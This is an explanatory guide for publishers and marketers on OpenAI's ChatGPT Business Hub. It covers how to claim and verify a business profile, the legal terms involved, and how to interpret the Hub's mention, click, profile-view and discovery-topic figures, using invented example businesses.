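# ChatGPT Business Hub: Visibility and Click Data for Publishers and Search Marketers

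## What Business Hub is and what site owners could see before it

Business Hub is an online portal where a company can see how often ChatGPT mentions it and how many people click through from ChatGPT to its website. OpenAI opened the portal on November 10, 2026 as part of Businesses in ChatGPT, a beta programme that lets companies manage a profile inside the assistant. A company first claims its profile by proving to OpenAI that it owns or may represent the business. Once verified, it can view these counts, correct its details and upload product feeds with prices and stock levels. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT* that the Hub was free at launch and open in the markets where OpenAI offers ChatGPT.

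The new figures cover ChatGPT's unpaid answers, meaning text in which no advertiser has paid for a place. Rijo (2026), in *Businesses gain ChatGPT click and mention counts in OpenAI's Business Hub*, pointed out that brands, retailers and agencies previously had no first-party numbers on those answers (figures from OpenAI itself). Rijo also noted that OpenAI hides the prompts behind each mention and that a click in its count is not a confirmed visit to the website. Instead of prompts, a business gets discovery topics, which OpenAI describes as "common themes across conversations where their website is cited" (quoted on launch day by Schwartz, 2026, in *Businesses in ChatGPT Now Live*).

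### How a website comes to appear in an answer

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to generate text. It can answer a question using only what the model learned in training, or it can search the web first and write an answer that draws on pages it retrieves. When it searches, the answer includes links to those pages as sources, called citations.

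Suppose someone asks which carry-on suitcase under $200 will survive a lot of flights. Two invented site owners have a stake in the answer: Harrow, a suitcase maker, and The Layover, a travel magazine that has tested Harrow's luggage.

If ChatGPT answers from the model alone, it might write a paragraph about shells and wheels and name Harrow as a durable choice. The name comes from the training text, which may have included The Layover's review, forum posts, shop listings and Harrow's own pages, but readers can't tell which of these mattered. The answer doesn't mention The Layover and may not include a link. If the person later types Harrow's address into a browser and buys the case, Harrow sees the sale but no sign that ChatGPT played a part.

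If ChatGPT searches first, it turns the question into one or more search queries, gets back a list of pages and takes text from some of them. The answer might again name Harrow, this time with a link to The Layover's review beside the sentence about durability. If the reader clicks the link, The Layover gets the visit and Harrow gets nothing it can measure.

Counts of names, citations and clicks would therefore give these two companies very different results from the same conversation. *ChatGPT builds mention and click charts for verified businesses* (Rijo, 2026) raised this problem before the launch, when nobody outside OpenAI knew which appearances the charts would include. "Mention" is easy to misread for the same reason. Semrush, which sells visibility tracking, warns in *ChatGPT Business Hub now shows mentions and clicks* that a brand name alone does not count as a mention.

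The model can also influence what a web search finds. Mohanadasan (2026), in *ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches*, read 60 conversations and found that ChatGPT put brand names in its search queries before it had fetched any pages. In the suitcase example, it might search for "Harrow carry-on durability" where a person would have typed "most durable carry-on". Sixty conversations are too few to show how common this is, but if it is common, a new suitcase maker could publish an excellent page and still lose out because the query already contains a competitor's name.

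Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product at OpenAI, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that ChatGPT generally searches the web when people look up a person, place or thing and need current information, and when they ask finance or health questions where accuracy matters. He also put ChatGPT's search volume at roughly one-fifth of Google's, counting any question that sends ChatGPT to the web as a search. Schwartz (2026), who reported the interview in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, found the ratio surprising because Google reports record search volume. Both claims can be true, since both services can grow at once, but the ratio is OpenAI's own estimate of its standing against a rival.

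### SEO, GEO and Search Console

Search engine optimization (SEO) is the work of getting web pages to rank higher in a search engine's unpaid results so that more people click on them. Practitioners change the wording and structure of pages, fix technical faults and try to get other sites to link to them. They can measure their progress fairly directly by checking a page's position in the results.

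Generative engine optimization (GEO) is a similar effort to get AI assistants to mention a brand or cite a page in their answers. Some marketers call much the same work answer engine optimization (AEO). In *A 3 Layer Framework to Measure AI Search Presence*, Solis contrasts traditional search, where people click through ranked links, with AI answers, which vary between sessions and can influence a purchase without a click. Both differences make GEO harder to measure. ChatGPT may name Harrow on Monday and omit it on Tuesday in reply to the same question, and a customer persuaded by Monday's answer may never click a link.

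Google Search Console is a free tool for site owners. It shows the queries for which a site appeared in Google Search, how many times it appeared (impressions), how many clicks it received and its average position. A publisher who sees that an article often appears for a query but gets few clicks can rewrite the headline. Microsoft offers a comparable service, Bing Webmaster Tools.

Site owners had wanted the same thing for AI answers for some time. In July 2025, Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, argued in an essay that ChatGPT, Perplexity (an AI search service) and similar platforms should build an "AI Search Console". He proposed counting an impression each time an AI answer referenced or quoted a site's content. When the first signs of Business Hub appeared 16 months later, Rijo judged that it covered a small part of what Gabe had asked for.

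### What site owners had before November 2026

The most solid evidence came from a website's own analytics. When someone clicks a link in ChatGPT, the site's software can often identify ChatGPT as the source and record a referral. Each referral is a real visit, but the total omits everyone who read an answer without clicking, as well as some people who did click. The agency Seer Interactive observed in *Seer's AI "Need-To-Knows" for June 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT's mobile app sends different referral data, so a site with a largely mobile audience can look less visited than it is.

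Khim (2026), in *AI Visibility Measurement*, put the loss much higher, saying that companies mislabel 80% to 90% of their leads from AI as organic, the usual label for visitors from unpaid search results. Khim advised marketers to ask customers how they had found the company and to track a set of prompts across several AI models, rather than rely on citations and referral traffic. The figure covers sales leads and is not a reliable guide to article views, where nobody fills in a form and the path from answer to page is usually shorter.

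Marketers could also pay for a visibility tracker, a service that typically sends AI systems a fixed set of prompts and records which brands and pages appear in the answers. A tracker could send ChatGPT the suitcase question every morning and report that Harrow appeared in four out of ten answers, but it could not measure how many real people had asked a similar question.

Advertisers had reports on their paid placements, but these did not show Harrow how often ChatGPT had mentioned its suitcases outside of ads. OpenAI had been building an advertising business in ChatGPT since February 2026, and on March 26 it announced that it would extend its pilot from the United States to Canada, Australia and New Zealand (OpenAI, 2026). By the summer, according to MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click*, a limited group of advertisers using ChatGPT's Ads Manager appeared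 to have access to a format in which a click opens a chat with the business's AI representative.

OpenAI gave ordinary businesses no figures on unpaid answers, but a small group of publishers received confidential reports. Vincent Terrasi described one in Search Engine Journal in December 2025, and Rijo repeats the numbers. One large publisher's top page appeared in 185,000 distinct conversations in a month and drew 3,800 clicks, a rate of about 2%. Because this was the publisher's best-performing page, it is a poor guide to what other sites should expect. The report does show that OpenAI was counting appearances and clicks for individual pages about a year before it offered counts to businesses in general.

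### The launch and the first reactions

Juozas Kaziukėnas, founder of the e-commerce research firm Marketplace Pulse, noticed early parts of the feature in August 2026. On November 6 he posted a screenshot of a banner inviting businesses to claim their place in ChatGPT, and the search trade press covered it within hours. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Creating ChatGPT Tools For Business For Analytics & Citations*, relayed his description of a daily chart of appearances and clicks, without prompts, user data or a comparison with competitors. Kaziukėnas thought the chart would not explain why the numbers rose or fell, but that marketers could combine it with trackers to check whether their GEO work was succeeding. In a second report the same day, *OpenAI testing business tools to track performance within ChatGPT*, Schwartz (2026) thought it was a beta feature. All the coverage at that stage relied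 on one person's view of an unreleased interface.

OpenAI confirmed the main points four days later in *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*, which also announced Business Agents, branded chat assistants that eligible online shops and service businesses in the United States can publish inside ChatGPT. A business can pay to promote its agent, so the free profile was connected to the advertising business from the first day. On November 22, *Connect Your ChatGPT Business Hub With ChatGPT Ad Account* (Schwartz, 2026) pointed out a button at the top of the Hub for linking an ad account.

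Early coverage was mostly practical and fairly positive. "Yes, we get click data!" Schwartz wrote on launch day, and two days later Petrosyan (2026) published a guide to claiming a site, *How to Submit Your Website to ChatGPT Business Hub*. Sterling (2026), in *ChatGBP, AI Sidebar, Google Says 99% Use It, Yahoo AI, the Broligarchs*, compared the profiles to Google Business Profiles, the listings that companies manage on Google, and called the Hub "a kind of GSC lite", referring to Google Search Console. By December 3, coverage had turned to comparing the AI visibility data that Google, OpenAI and Microsoft were each reporting from their own systems. Forrester (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, And Microsoft Now Report AI Visibility*, argued that the three sets of numbers will never agree because each company counts something different.

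### How many people use ChatGPT, and what they ask

At the launch, OpenAI said 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week. A week earlier, Fry had said the figure was one billion only two months before. But much of their use of ChatGPT has little to do with websites, and OpenAI publishes data that give some idea of the proportions.

Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reported on October 27 that about one in five consumer ChatGPT messages now seek information, roughly the same share as writing tasks. The figure comes from OpenAI Signals, a dataset in which an automated classifier sorts a million messages a month, each a single prompt, into seven topics. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reported that writing made up 21.4% of messages in September 2026, down from 34.1% in July 2024, while practical guidance led with 28.1%. The one-in-five share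 describes the mix of messages within ChatGPT and is unrelated to Fry's comparison with Google.

The information-seeking share is probably too narrow a measure of the use relevant to publishers. It excludes practical guidance, which includes how-to advice and questions about health and fitness, subjects many publishers write about. But a message can also seek information and get an answer from the model alone, with no page cited. The dataset separately labels the intent behind a message, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines "asking" as seeking information or clarification. That label applies across all seven topics, so its share is a different measure from the one-in-five figure.

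The sample covers adults on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI leaves out enterprise accounts, its coding agent Codex, and people who have deleted their accounts or refused to let the company train on their data. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, explains that the October release enlarged the monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million and restated the earlier months, so the new series is not directly comparable with OpenAI's earlier one. Southern found a smaller rise in information-seeking than the earlier data had suggested.

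Commercial questions make up a much smaller part of the total. A week after the launch, Southern (2026) reported in *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel* that 6.9% of ChatGPT conversations in a panel of US users showed an intention to buy, and that most responses named no brand. A low count in the Hub therefore doesn't necessarily mean that ChatGPT favours a business's competitors.

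## Deciding whether to claim a business, and claiming it

For most companies that qualify, claiming a profile is worth the small effort. OpenAI currently charges nothing, verification takes a phone call or one change to a website's domain settings, and only verified businesses can see the mention and click counts. Sterling, who used the domain method in November, answered "Probably yes" to the question of whether to claim a profile. Publishers should first check whether OpenAI accepts media companies and what legal terms they would be agreeing to, especially if they are suing OpenAI or selling it access to their archive.

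### Who can claim a profile

OpenAI invites "any eligible business" to apply if it is in a place where ChatGPT is available. Rijo reports that eligibility depends on the company's industry, its location, and the outcome of OpenAI's verification and integrity checks. The person who manages the profile must own the business or have authority to represent it. According to Sterling, both online and local businesses can have profiles, so a company without a shop or office open to the public can apply.

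The industry condition is the one most likely to affect a publisher. OpenAI's invitation to "any eligible business" neither names nor excludes news and media companies, so a publisher shouldn't assume it qualifies. The rules are in OpenAI's Businesses in ChatGPT policy, which is separate from its Business Agents policy. A publisher should look for its category there before starting verification.

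Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), anyone who accesses or uses the programme is also subject to the Businesses in ChatGPT Terms, so even trying to claim a profile to see what happens can have legal consequences. A refusal might also be hard to interpret, since the cause could be the industry, the location or a failed check on the applicant.

Some publishers run more than one kind of business. If The Layover, the invented travel magazine, also sold maps and guidebooks online, its shop might qualify as a retailer even if its journalism didn't qualify. The company would then need to find out whether the counts for the shop's profile included citations of the magazine's articles.

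### What claiming does for a business

A verified profile carries a blue checkmark, and its owner can edit the details on it. For Harrow, the invented suitcase maker, the product feed is probably the most useful part. Without one, ChatGPT would have to take prices from the web, where it might find last year's price on a reseller's site.

The Layover tests suitcases but doesn't sell them, so it has nothing to put in a feed, and few readers ask ChatGPT for a magazine's phone number. It would claim its profile mainly for the data, which Sterling calls "pretty thin". Digiday's *Publishers are hunting for AI prompt data* described the alternative of buying estimates from outside companies.

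OpenAI does not guarantee that a claimed business will appear or rank well in ChatGPT's answers, nor does it promise to use the information the business supplies. On its sign-up page, *Businesses in ChatGPT*, OpenAI writes that ChatGPT "may use this information to answer customer questions." Rijo noted that this is a weaker commitment than the one in the launch announcement.

Sterling suspects that claiming will improve visibility somewhat anyway. This is untested but plausible for a shop. Suppose someone asks for a carry-on under $200, and Harrow's feed lists one at $189. With a current price showing that the case fits the budget, ChatGPT might include Harrow in an answer that would otherwise have left it out. The argument is weaker for The Layover, because ChatGPT cites the magazine's review for its content, which a corrected business address doesn't improve.

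A publisher with several magazines could test whether claiming a profile makes a business appear more often in answers. It could claim half of its magazines, chosen at random, and record how often every magazine appears in answers to the same prompts before and after. Comparing businesses that have claimed profiles with businesses that haven't would not settle the question, because the companies that claim early are likely to be the ones already working hardest on their visibility and might appear more often for that reason.

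### The terms, and what they mean for publishers

OpenAI changed the Hub's terms within a month of the launch, after concerns that the original wording could restrict businesses' legal claims. Digiday reported the change in "OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns".

Terms of service can restrict a company's legal claims in several ways, some of which would harm a publisher much more than others. A release gives up claims that a company already has. A broad enough release could cover a copyright claim over articles that OpenAI had used years earlier to train its models. Under an arbitration clause, the company keeps its claim but must take it to a private arbitrator instead of a court. A class-action waiver stops a company from joining others in a single lawsuit, and a liability cap limits how much money it can recover. The concern that Digiday reported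 could fit any of these, so a publisher's lawyer should look for all of them in the current terms and check whether each covers only disputes about the Hub or any dispute with OpenAI.

The rewrite also means a company that claimed its profile in the first days may have agreed to different wording from one that claims today. Early claimants should check which version they accepted and whether the new terms replace the old ones for existing users. Anyone claiming now should save a dated copy of the terms.

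OpenAI updated its general service terms on November 13, three days after the launch. On this subject, the general terms do little more than refer businesses to the separate Businesses in ChatGPT Terms, so the update should not be mistaken for the rewrite. Under the general terms, OpenAI offers beta services "as-is" and excludes them from any promise to cover a customer's legal costs and losses. It also does not promise that a beta service will be free of errors or that content in it will be safe from loss. Because Businesses in ChatGPT is in beta, a company that plans to rely on the counts should export or write them down regularly.

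A publisher that is suing OpenAI would be wise to have its lawyers approve the terms before anyone in the marketing or audience team opens the Hub. This is more pressing because a claimant must have authority to represent the business. If an employee confirms that authority, the company may find it harder to argue later that the employee had no power to accept the terms. The lawyers may also want the mention counts as evidence of how often ChatGPT shows the publisher's work, and would then need to check whether the terms limit what a business may do with those counts. At worst, the publisher would lose some weeks of data by waiting, a small loss compared with damage to a copyright claim.

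A publisher that licenses its content to OpenAI has a different problem, because its existing contract may conflict with the service terms. OpenAI gives those terms priority over any conflicting agreement that governs a customer's use of its services. This may not apply to a pure content licence, but it probably applies to part of a deal that also gives the newsroom access to ChatGPT or OpenAI's programming tools. A publisher with such a deal should ask its OpenAI contact to confirm in writing which document prevails. Any publisher with a licence should also ask whether it is already entitled to usage reports, since OpenAI was giving some publishers confidential figures in 2025.

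Publishers can move between these two groups. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reported in June that the Brazilian newspaper Folha had settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal. A publisher with no dispute today may have one next year, or may want to use the possibility of a lawsuit in negotiations, so it also has reason to read the same clauses carefully.

### Finding the profile and proving ownership

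The claim starts in Business Hub, which OpenAI links from its sign-up page. Using a ChatGPT account that belongs to the company is much safer than using an employee's personal one. In *Assistance Required for Managing Domain Verification Across Different Account Types*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum about an older feature, someone who had verified a domain from a personal account could not verify it again for their team, even after deleting the DNS record. The Hub may handle this better, but using a company account avoids the risk.

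The claimant should also check that the profile is for the right business. Newspapers often share names such as "The Times" or "The Herald", and a magazine may have the same name as its parent company. The quickest way to check is to compare the website address on the profile with the publication's own.

Schwartz lists two ways to prove the connection: a text or phone call to the business's main number, or a DNS record.

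**Phone verification** will usually be faster for a small company whose owner answers the phone. It is more awkward for a publisher whose main number leads to a recorded menu or a busy reception desk. A landline may not accept texts, and a receptionist may not know what the call is about, so the code may never reach the person claiming the profile. It helps to warn reception beforehand. Reception staff should also know not to pass on a code that nobody in the company has requested, because an outsider may be trying to claim the profile.

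**By DNS record.** The Domain Name System (DNS) is the public directory that computers use to find the server behind a web address. A domain's owner can also publish short pieces of text there, called TXT records. To verify a domain this way, the owner publishes a unique code from OpenAI in a TXT record, and OpenAI looks it up. Only someone who controls the domain's settings could have put the code there.

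In other OpenAI products that check domains, the record looks like this:

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Type | TXT |
| Name | @ (or blank, if the DNS provider requires it) |
| Value | openai-domain-verification=EXAMPLE-CODE |

The example value follows the format a user posted in *GPT Builder domain verification fails*, but the code at the end is invented. The @ sign stands for the domain itself. A claimant should copy the name and value exactly as the Hub displays them, even if they differ from this example.

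At many publishers, the person who wants the data cannot edit the DNS settings because an IT department or parent company controls them, and a request may take days. OpenAI's instructions for a related task, verifying a domain for company sign-in, give claimants seven days to finish before they have to start again. The Hub may set a different limit, but it makes sense to find someone who can edit the settings before generating a code.

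### When DNS verification fails

Checks probably fail most often because people run them too soon. A new record can take up to 24 hours to spread across the internet's DNS servers, according to OpenAI's sign-in instructions. A free public DNS lookup tool will show whether the record is visible yet.

If the record is still missing after a day, someone has probably entered it in the wrong place. Companies often buy a domain from one provider and manage its DNS with another, and a record added at the first provider has no effect. Another common mistake is typing the full domain into the name field when the provider adds the domain automatically. This creates the record at a doubled address such as harrow.com.harrow.com, where OpenAI will not look for it.

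Sometimes the check fails even though the record is visible. In *GPT Builder domain verification fails*, a public lookup found the record, but OpenAI's page returned an "unsupported content type" error in several browsers. This error suggests a fault in OpenAI's software, so changing the DNS settings again is unlikely to fix it. The claimant should save screenshots of the error and the public lookup, then contact OpenAI's support team.

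A blank code is another fault the claimant can't fix. In *Domain verification TXT record not generated (blank value)*, a user who retried a failed verification got the usual instructions with no value to copy. Someone replied that, in their experience two years earlier, each code worked only once and the user had to keep the verification window open until the record appeared. The seven-day limit in OpenAI's sign-in instructions suggests the process is less strict now, at least for that product. Keeping the window open is still easy and may avoid the problem.

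The most serious message is that another organization has already verified the domain. For a publisher, the likely explanation is harmless, such as a former agency, a colleague in another department or the parent company having verified it first. For sign-in domains, OpenAI tells customers to contact its support team or their account team before they try to remove an existing verification. That is good advice here too, because employees may need the earlier verification to log in to ChatGPT, and removing it could lock them out.

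ChatGPT Business is sometimes confused with Businesses in ChatGPT because of the similar names. ChatGPT Business is a paid plan that gives a team a shared workspace, and it has nothing to do with owning a profile in Businesses in ChatGPT. A company that has verified its domain for the plan may still need to claim its public profile.

### The identity check

After the DNS check, Sterling also had to verify his identity. He found the process "fairly simple but not friction-free". The second check makes sense because a DNS record proves control of a domain but doesn't show who is applying. A freelance web developer, for example, may be able to edit the DNS settings of a dozen clients without having authority to speak for any of them.

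The applicant should therefore be someone who can show a connection to the company. Problems are more likely when the company's legal name differs from the name readers know, as it does at many magazines, so a registration document that connects the two names helps. If the profile has no blue checkmark after the DNS check succeeds, the claim is probably still waiting at this stage.

### Correcting details and adding products

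After verification, the owner should correct the profile's details, then start a new conversation and ask ChatGPT a few plain questions about the business. Old information may still appear, because ChatGPT can also draw on its training and on other websites. If a wrong address or an old name persists, the owner can check the page that ChatGPT cites for it. Correcting that page may help more than editing the Hub profile again.

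Companies that sell products can then add a feed. The main risk is that it falls out of date. If Harrow ends a sale on its website but doesn't update the feed, ChatGPT may quote the old sale price and send Harrow customers who feel misled. A feed that updates automatically from the shop's stock system avoids this. A small shop without such a system may be safer with a short feed of its main products than with a full list that nobody maintains.

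A missing product may also have broken OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026) set eligibility standards for products and merchants in ChatGPT's shopping features and prohibit categories such as adult content and gambling. A seller can check a missing product against the policy but may find no violation, because OpenAI also reserves the right to remove a listing for any reason.

### Shortcuts for Shopify merchants, advertisers and Enterprise customers

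Claiming a business is easiest for merchants who use Shopify, a service for running online shops. Rijo reports that they can connect their store from the Hub or from Shopify's admin pages, and that OpenAI expects this to simplify verification. Shopify's catalogue then supplies their product details, prices and stock levels automatically. Merchants review these and, if they qualify for a Business Agent, can preview and publish one.

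Eligible Shopify products were available in ChatGPT before the Hub opened, so a Shopify merchant doesn't need to claim a profile just to get its products into ChatGPT. A rise in ChatGPT sales after claiming may also have another cause. Shopify told investors on November 3 that orders from AI searches were up 3.3 times on the year before. It did not disclose the starting number, so the figure shows fast growth but not how many orders a merchant can expect.

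Advertisers and customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's plan for large organizations, can claim a business through their OpenAI representative. This is useful even for a publisher that could easily complete verification itself, because it can ask the representative whether media companies qualify and which terms apply before accepting them.

### Groups with several websites, and agencies

It is unclear how the Hub treats a company that owns many publications. A magazine group might want one profile for each magazine, to compare them, or a single profile that covers every website it owns. If the group verifies the parent company's domain first, it could get a profile for a corporate site that hardly anyone visits. A group with an OpenAI representative should ask how the Hub handles this. A group without one can claim a single magazine, see which pages the data appears to cover, and then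 decide about the others.

An agency can meet the rule on authority if the business authorizes it to act as its representative. It is safer, though, for the business to claim the profile from its own account and give the agency whatever access the Hub allows. If the agency claims the profile and the two later stop working together, the business may have to ask OpenAI to return it. If the agency has to make the claim, the contract should state that the profile and its data belong to the client and that the agency will hand them over when the contract ends.

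### Business Agents

Customers can open a company's Business Agent, its branded chat assistant, from a button on the profile. Sterling explains that the agent answers from material the business supplies, including its profile, website and product data, and that the business can set guidelines for its answers. In OpenAI's example, quoted by Schwartz, a shopper asks how two products differ and which one suits their needs. Harrow's agent could do this for two of its suitcases, but if the returns page on Harrow's website were out of date, the agent might give a customer the wrong policy. Harrow should test it on common questions before publishing. Kanchwala reported that the agents, like the Hub, were free at launch. Only eligible US shops and online service businesses can have one. A magazine that sells digital subscriptions should check the categories in the Business Agents policy to see whether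 it qualifies before spending time on an agent. OpenAI can remove an agent at any time without notice, so a company should keep its ordinary customer service running alongside it.

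## What the report shows, and how it compares with Google Search Console

Business Hub gives a verified business three totals: mentions, profile views and website clicks. It also has a chart of mentions over time and a list of the top five discovery topics. Everything-PR's *ChatGPT Business Hub* (2026) reports that all of these appear on a Brand insights tab, next to an Agent insights tab for companies that have a Business Agent. Owners can view a seven-day or 28-day period.

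A publisher can use these figures to tell roughly whether ChatGPT is sending it more readers than before, but not which articles they came to read or what they had asked. Some of the definitions are also vague, so a publisher should know what each number might include before showing it to managers or advertisers.

### Mentions

OpenAI's announcement, as Schwartz quoted it, offers the "number of mentions and website clicks a business receives." This wording doesn't make clear whether a name without a link counts as a mention. Semrush says that a brand name alone isn't enough, but Everything-PR describes the figure as "How often ChatGPT named the business", which suggests that it is.

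For now, it is safer to assume that Semrush is right, because it names a specific exclusion, while Everything-PR's phrase could just be a loose summary. However, Semrush sells visibility tracking and benefits if the free count looks incomplete. A company that plans to quote its mentions to clients or investors should ask OpenAI for the definition in writing.

Before the launch, Rijo said the count might include names in the text, product cards, citations and sidebar links. The table shows how the question of what counts as an appearance applies to Harrow and The Layover.

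| What the answer contains | Mention for Harrow? | Mention for The Layover? |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow's name, with no link | No, if Semrush is right | No |
| Harrow's name and a link to Harrow's website | Probably | No |
| Harrow's name and a link to The Layover's review | Unclear | Unclear |
| The Layover's name and a link to its review | No, unless the answer also names Harrow | Probably |

How OpenAI counts mentions matters most to publishers when ChatGPT names a product and links to a review of it. If the link doesn't count as a mention of the magazine, The Layover could supply the evidence for thousands of answers and still have very few mentions. The magazine might notice the undercount by looking at its clicks. If the Hub reported 40 mentions and 60 clicks, many of the clicks probably came from answers that OpenAI didn't count as mentions.

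It is also unclear whether the Hub counts mentions by answer or by conversation. If someone asks about carry-on suitcases, then asks four follow-up questions, and ChatGPT mentions Harrow every time, that could count as five mentions or one. The confidential report that one large publisher received in 2025 gave both kinds of count. The click rate of about 2% for that publisher's top page counted each conversation once. If the page had appeared three times in the average conversation, the same clicks would be about 0.7% of appearances.

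Mentions are also hard to interpret because some people type the business's name themselves. A customer who asks how to return a Harrow suitcase already knows the company, while someone who asks for a durable carry-on may first learn of it from the answer. If the Hub counts both answers, Harrow's mentions could rise because hundreds of owners are asking ChatGPT about a faulty wheel, and the marketing team might mistake the increase for success.

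Microsoft has started to separate these groups in Clarity, its free website analytics tool. Clarity now splits AI citations into branded and non-branded ones, as Manic (2026) reported in August in *Microsoft Clarity Now Separates Branded And Non-Branded AI Citations*. OpenAI's discovery topics might give a rough idea of the split, since a topic about returns or repairs would suggest that existing customers are asking. But OpenAI bases the topics on citations of the website, so they may not cover the same conversations as the mentions.

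A small business could test whether the report counts mentions without links. Suppose Harrow normally gets about five mentions a day. On one day, 20 employees each hold five separate conversations in which ChatGPT names Harrow without linking to anything. If the chart rises by about 100, those mentions count. If it doesn't move, the test is inconclusive, because OpenAI might filter out unusual activity. Recording the test date would help prevent anyone from later mistaking the jump for real interest.

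### Website clicks

Website clicks, which Everything-PR defines as recorded clicks on links to the business's site, are the easiest of the three totals to understand and, for most publishers, the most useful. A click means that someone chose to open a link to the site, whatever OpenAI counts as a mention.

The figure is best read as a number of clicks, although Schwartz and others describe it as the number of people who click. One reader who opens three of The Layover's reviews from the same answer might add three to the total, so it would be wrong to report 300 clicks as 300 readers.

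It's also unclear which links OpenAI includes. ChatGPT can link to a website from a citation or a product card, and a business's profile may link to it too. By comparison, Google's report for business listings defines website clicks as the number of times people clicked the website link on the Business Profile, so a shop owner knows exactly which link is counted.

Harrow and The Layover could have very different click totals even if ChatGPT treated them equally well. Many people buy suitcases from department stores and large online retailers. If ChatGPT recommends a Harrow case but links to a retailer, the click shouldn't appear in Harrow's total, though Harrow may still make the sale. The Layover publishes its reviews only on its own site, so its total should include more of the clicks its reviews produce.

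A publisher with several web addresses needs to know which ones the total covers. The Layover, for example, might keep its articles, newsletter and shop at three different addresses. If the Hub counts only clicks to the address the company verified, the total could leave out every click to a large newsletter. Comparing the total with the website's own analytics would help to reveal this, although the numbers won't match exactly because some clicks are never recorded as visits.

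### Profile views

Everything-PR and Schwartz both list profile views among the figures in the Hub. Judging by the name, this is probably the number of times people opened the company's profile in ChatGPT. It is unclear from the name whether the total includes repeat views by the same person or the owner's own visits.

Google says it counts each person who views a business's profile once a day, and doesn't count every appearance of the business on Google as a view. It also adjusts the number of requests for directions to account for repeated taps, cancelled requests and spam. Without similar rules from OpenAI, a company can't reliably compare its views on the two services. Forty views on ChatGPT could come from 40 customers, or from two employees checking the listing repeatedly.

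This total is probably the least important one for publishers, because readers have little reason to open a magazine's profile when a citation already takes them to the article. It matters more to a shop or a plumber, whose profile can help a customer decide whether to get in touch. A sudden rise might still be worth investigating for any company, since it could mean that people are checking whether a story about the business is true.

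### Discovery topics

Discovery topics come from conversations where ChatGPT cited the business's website, while mentions are based on appearances of the business itself. The topics may be more relevant to The Layover than the mention count because they cover conversations where ChatGPT used its articles as a source.

Five topics are enough for a company that sells three kinds of suitcase, but very few for a magazine with thousands of articles. The Layover might see "carry-on luggage" at the top of its list and have no way to tell whether ChatGPT was citing its latest buying guide or an eight-year-old review of a discontinued case. It would need to know which before deciding whether to update either page.

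Everything-PR doesn't mention a citation count for each topic. If the report doesn't include one, publishers can't tell whether the leading topic accounts for most of their site's citations or only slightly more than the second. It's also unclear how broad a topic can be. OpenAI could group conversations under "travel" or under "suitcases for budget airlines", and the narrower label would be far more useful to an editor.

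The list can still show topics a publisher didn't expect. Suppose The Layover is run as a magazine about luggage and hotels, but its top topic is travel insurance. ChatGPT may be relying on one old explainer that nobody has checked for years. An editor could find the site's insurance articles, see which ones get visits from ChatGPT, and correct any outdated advice. That makes the topics worth checking once a month, even without a count.

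Topics also don't show whether an answer was favourable. "Suitcase durability" might come from conversations in which ChatGPT praised Harrow's wheels or warned people about them. Harrow can ask ChatGPT a few questions on the topic to see what it tends to say, but its prompts may differ from those in the conversations the report covers.

### Dates and daily figures

The Hub's seven-day and 28-day periods are easier to compare over time than calendar months. Both contain whole weeks, so a site that is busy at weekends has the same number of weekends in every total of the same length. But a publisher who compares a 28-day total with a monthly report could mistake extra days for growth. December, for example, has 31 days, almost 11% more than the Hub's longer period.

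If the seven-day period moves forward each day, its total can fall on a day when clicks are normal. Suppose Harrow usually gets two clicks a day, then gets 20 on a Monday when a celebrity is photographed with one of its suitcases. The seven-day total rises from 14 to 32 and stays there until the following Monday, when the busy day drops out of the period and the total returns to 14. Someone who checked the report only on that second Monday would see a fall of more than half.

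The simplest way to avoid this is to record the seven-day total on the same weekday each week. Those totals don't overlap, so Harrow can add them up in a spreadsheet. The 28-day totals are harder to compare. If Harrow checks them a week apart, the two periods share 21 days, so even a large change will look small. Harrow would have to wait four weeks for a total that shares no days with the last one.

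Rijo reported that Juozas Kaziukėnas, who saw an early version in November, described a chart with daily counts of both appearances and clicks. After the launch, Everything-PR described a trend chart for mentions only. A publisher that wants a history of its clicks should therefore keep its own record from the first week. If OpenAI later changes how it counts, the publisher can also use that record to see when the change happened.

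It is unclear which time zone the Hub uses to set the start of each day. This hardly matters for a weekly total, but it could matter to an Australian news site trying to match a jump in mentions with a story it published on Tuesday morning, when it is still Monday in California.

### What OpenAI withholds

OpenAI says it doesn't give businesses access to users' conversations, including chats with Business Agents. It provides only aggregated figures, which appear only once activity passes certain thresholds. Everything-PR notes that OpenAI hasn't said what those thresholds are. The Hub also has no figures on competitors and no ranking.

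The most likely reason for hiding conversations is to protect users' privacy. People tell ChatGPT things they wouldn't type into a search box. A family lawyer in a small town might recognize a client from a single prompt about a divorce, even without a name. Combining many conversations and leaving out small groups makes it much harder to identify anyone.

Google has a similar problem with search queries and handles it by leaving rare ones out of Search Console. That approach would work less well for ChatGPT. Thousands of people may search for "best carry-on suitcase", but a prompt might run to several sentences about someone's trip, budget and back pain. Few prompts would repeat word for word, so showing only the common ones would hide nearly all of them. Broad topics are a reasonable compromise, although OpenAI could make them more useful by showing more than five.

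Privacy is a weaker explanation for the lack of figures on competitors, since a total for a rival company would reveal nothing about individual users. But rivals might object to having their figures shared, and OpenAI would have to decide which companies count as rivals. For example, The Layover competes with other travel magazines for subscribers, but in an answer about suitcases it competes with any site that reviews luggage, including Harrow's own.

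The thresholds affect small businesses most. If a local newspaper's mentions don't appear, ChatGPT may still have mentioned it, but too few times to pass the threshold. The newspaper should leave that week blank in its spreadsheet, because a zero would make any later figure look like a sudden increase. The same caution applies to a niche subject missing from the topics.

Everything-PR describes no breakdown by page or country, no way to export the figures and no API that would let other software collect them automatically. A publisher can check its own account for these features, since OpenAI may add to the beta at any time. Without an export or API, it can copy a few totals by hand each week, which takes about a minute. The lack of a country breakdown is a bigger problem for a site that earns most of its advertising revenue from readers in one country, because it can't tell how many of its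 clicks come from there.

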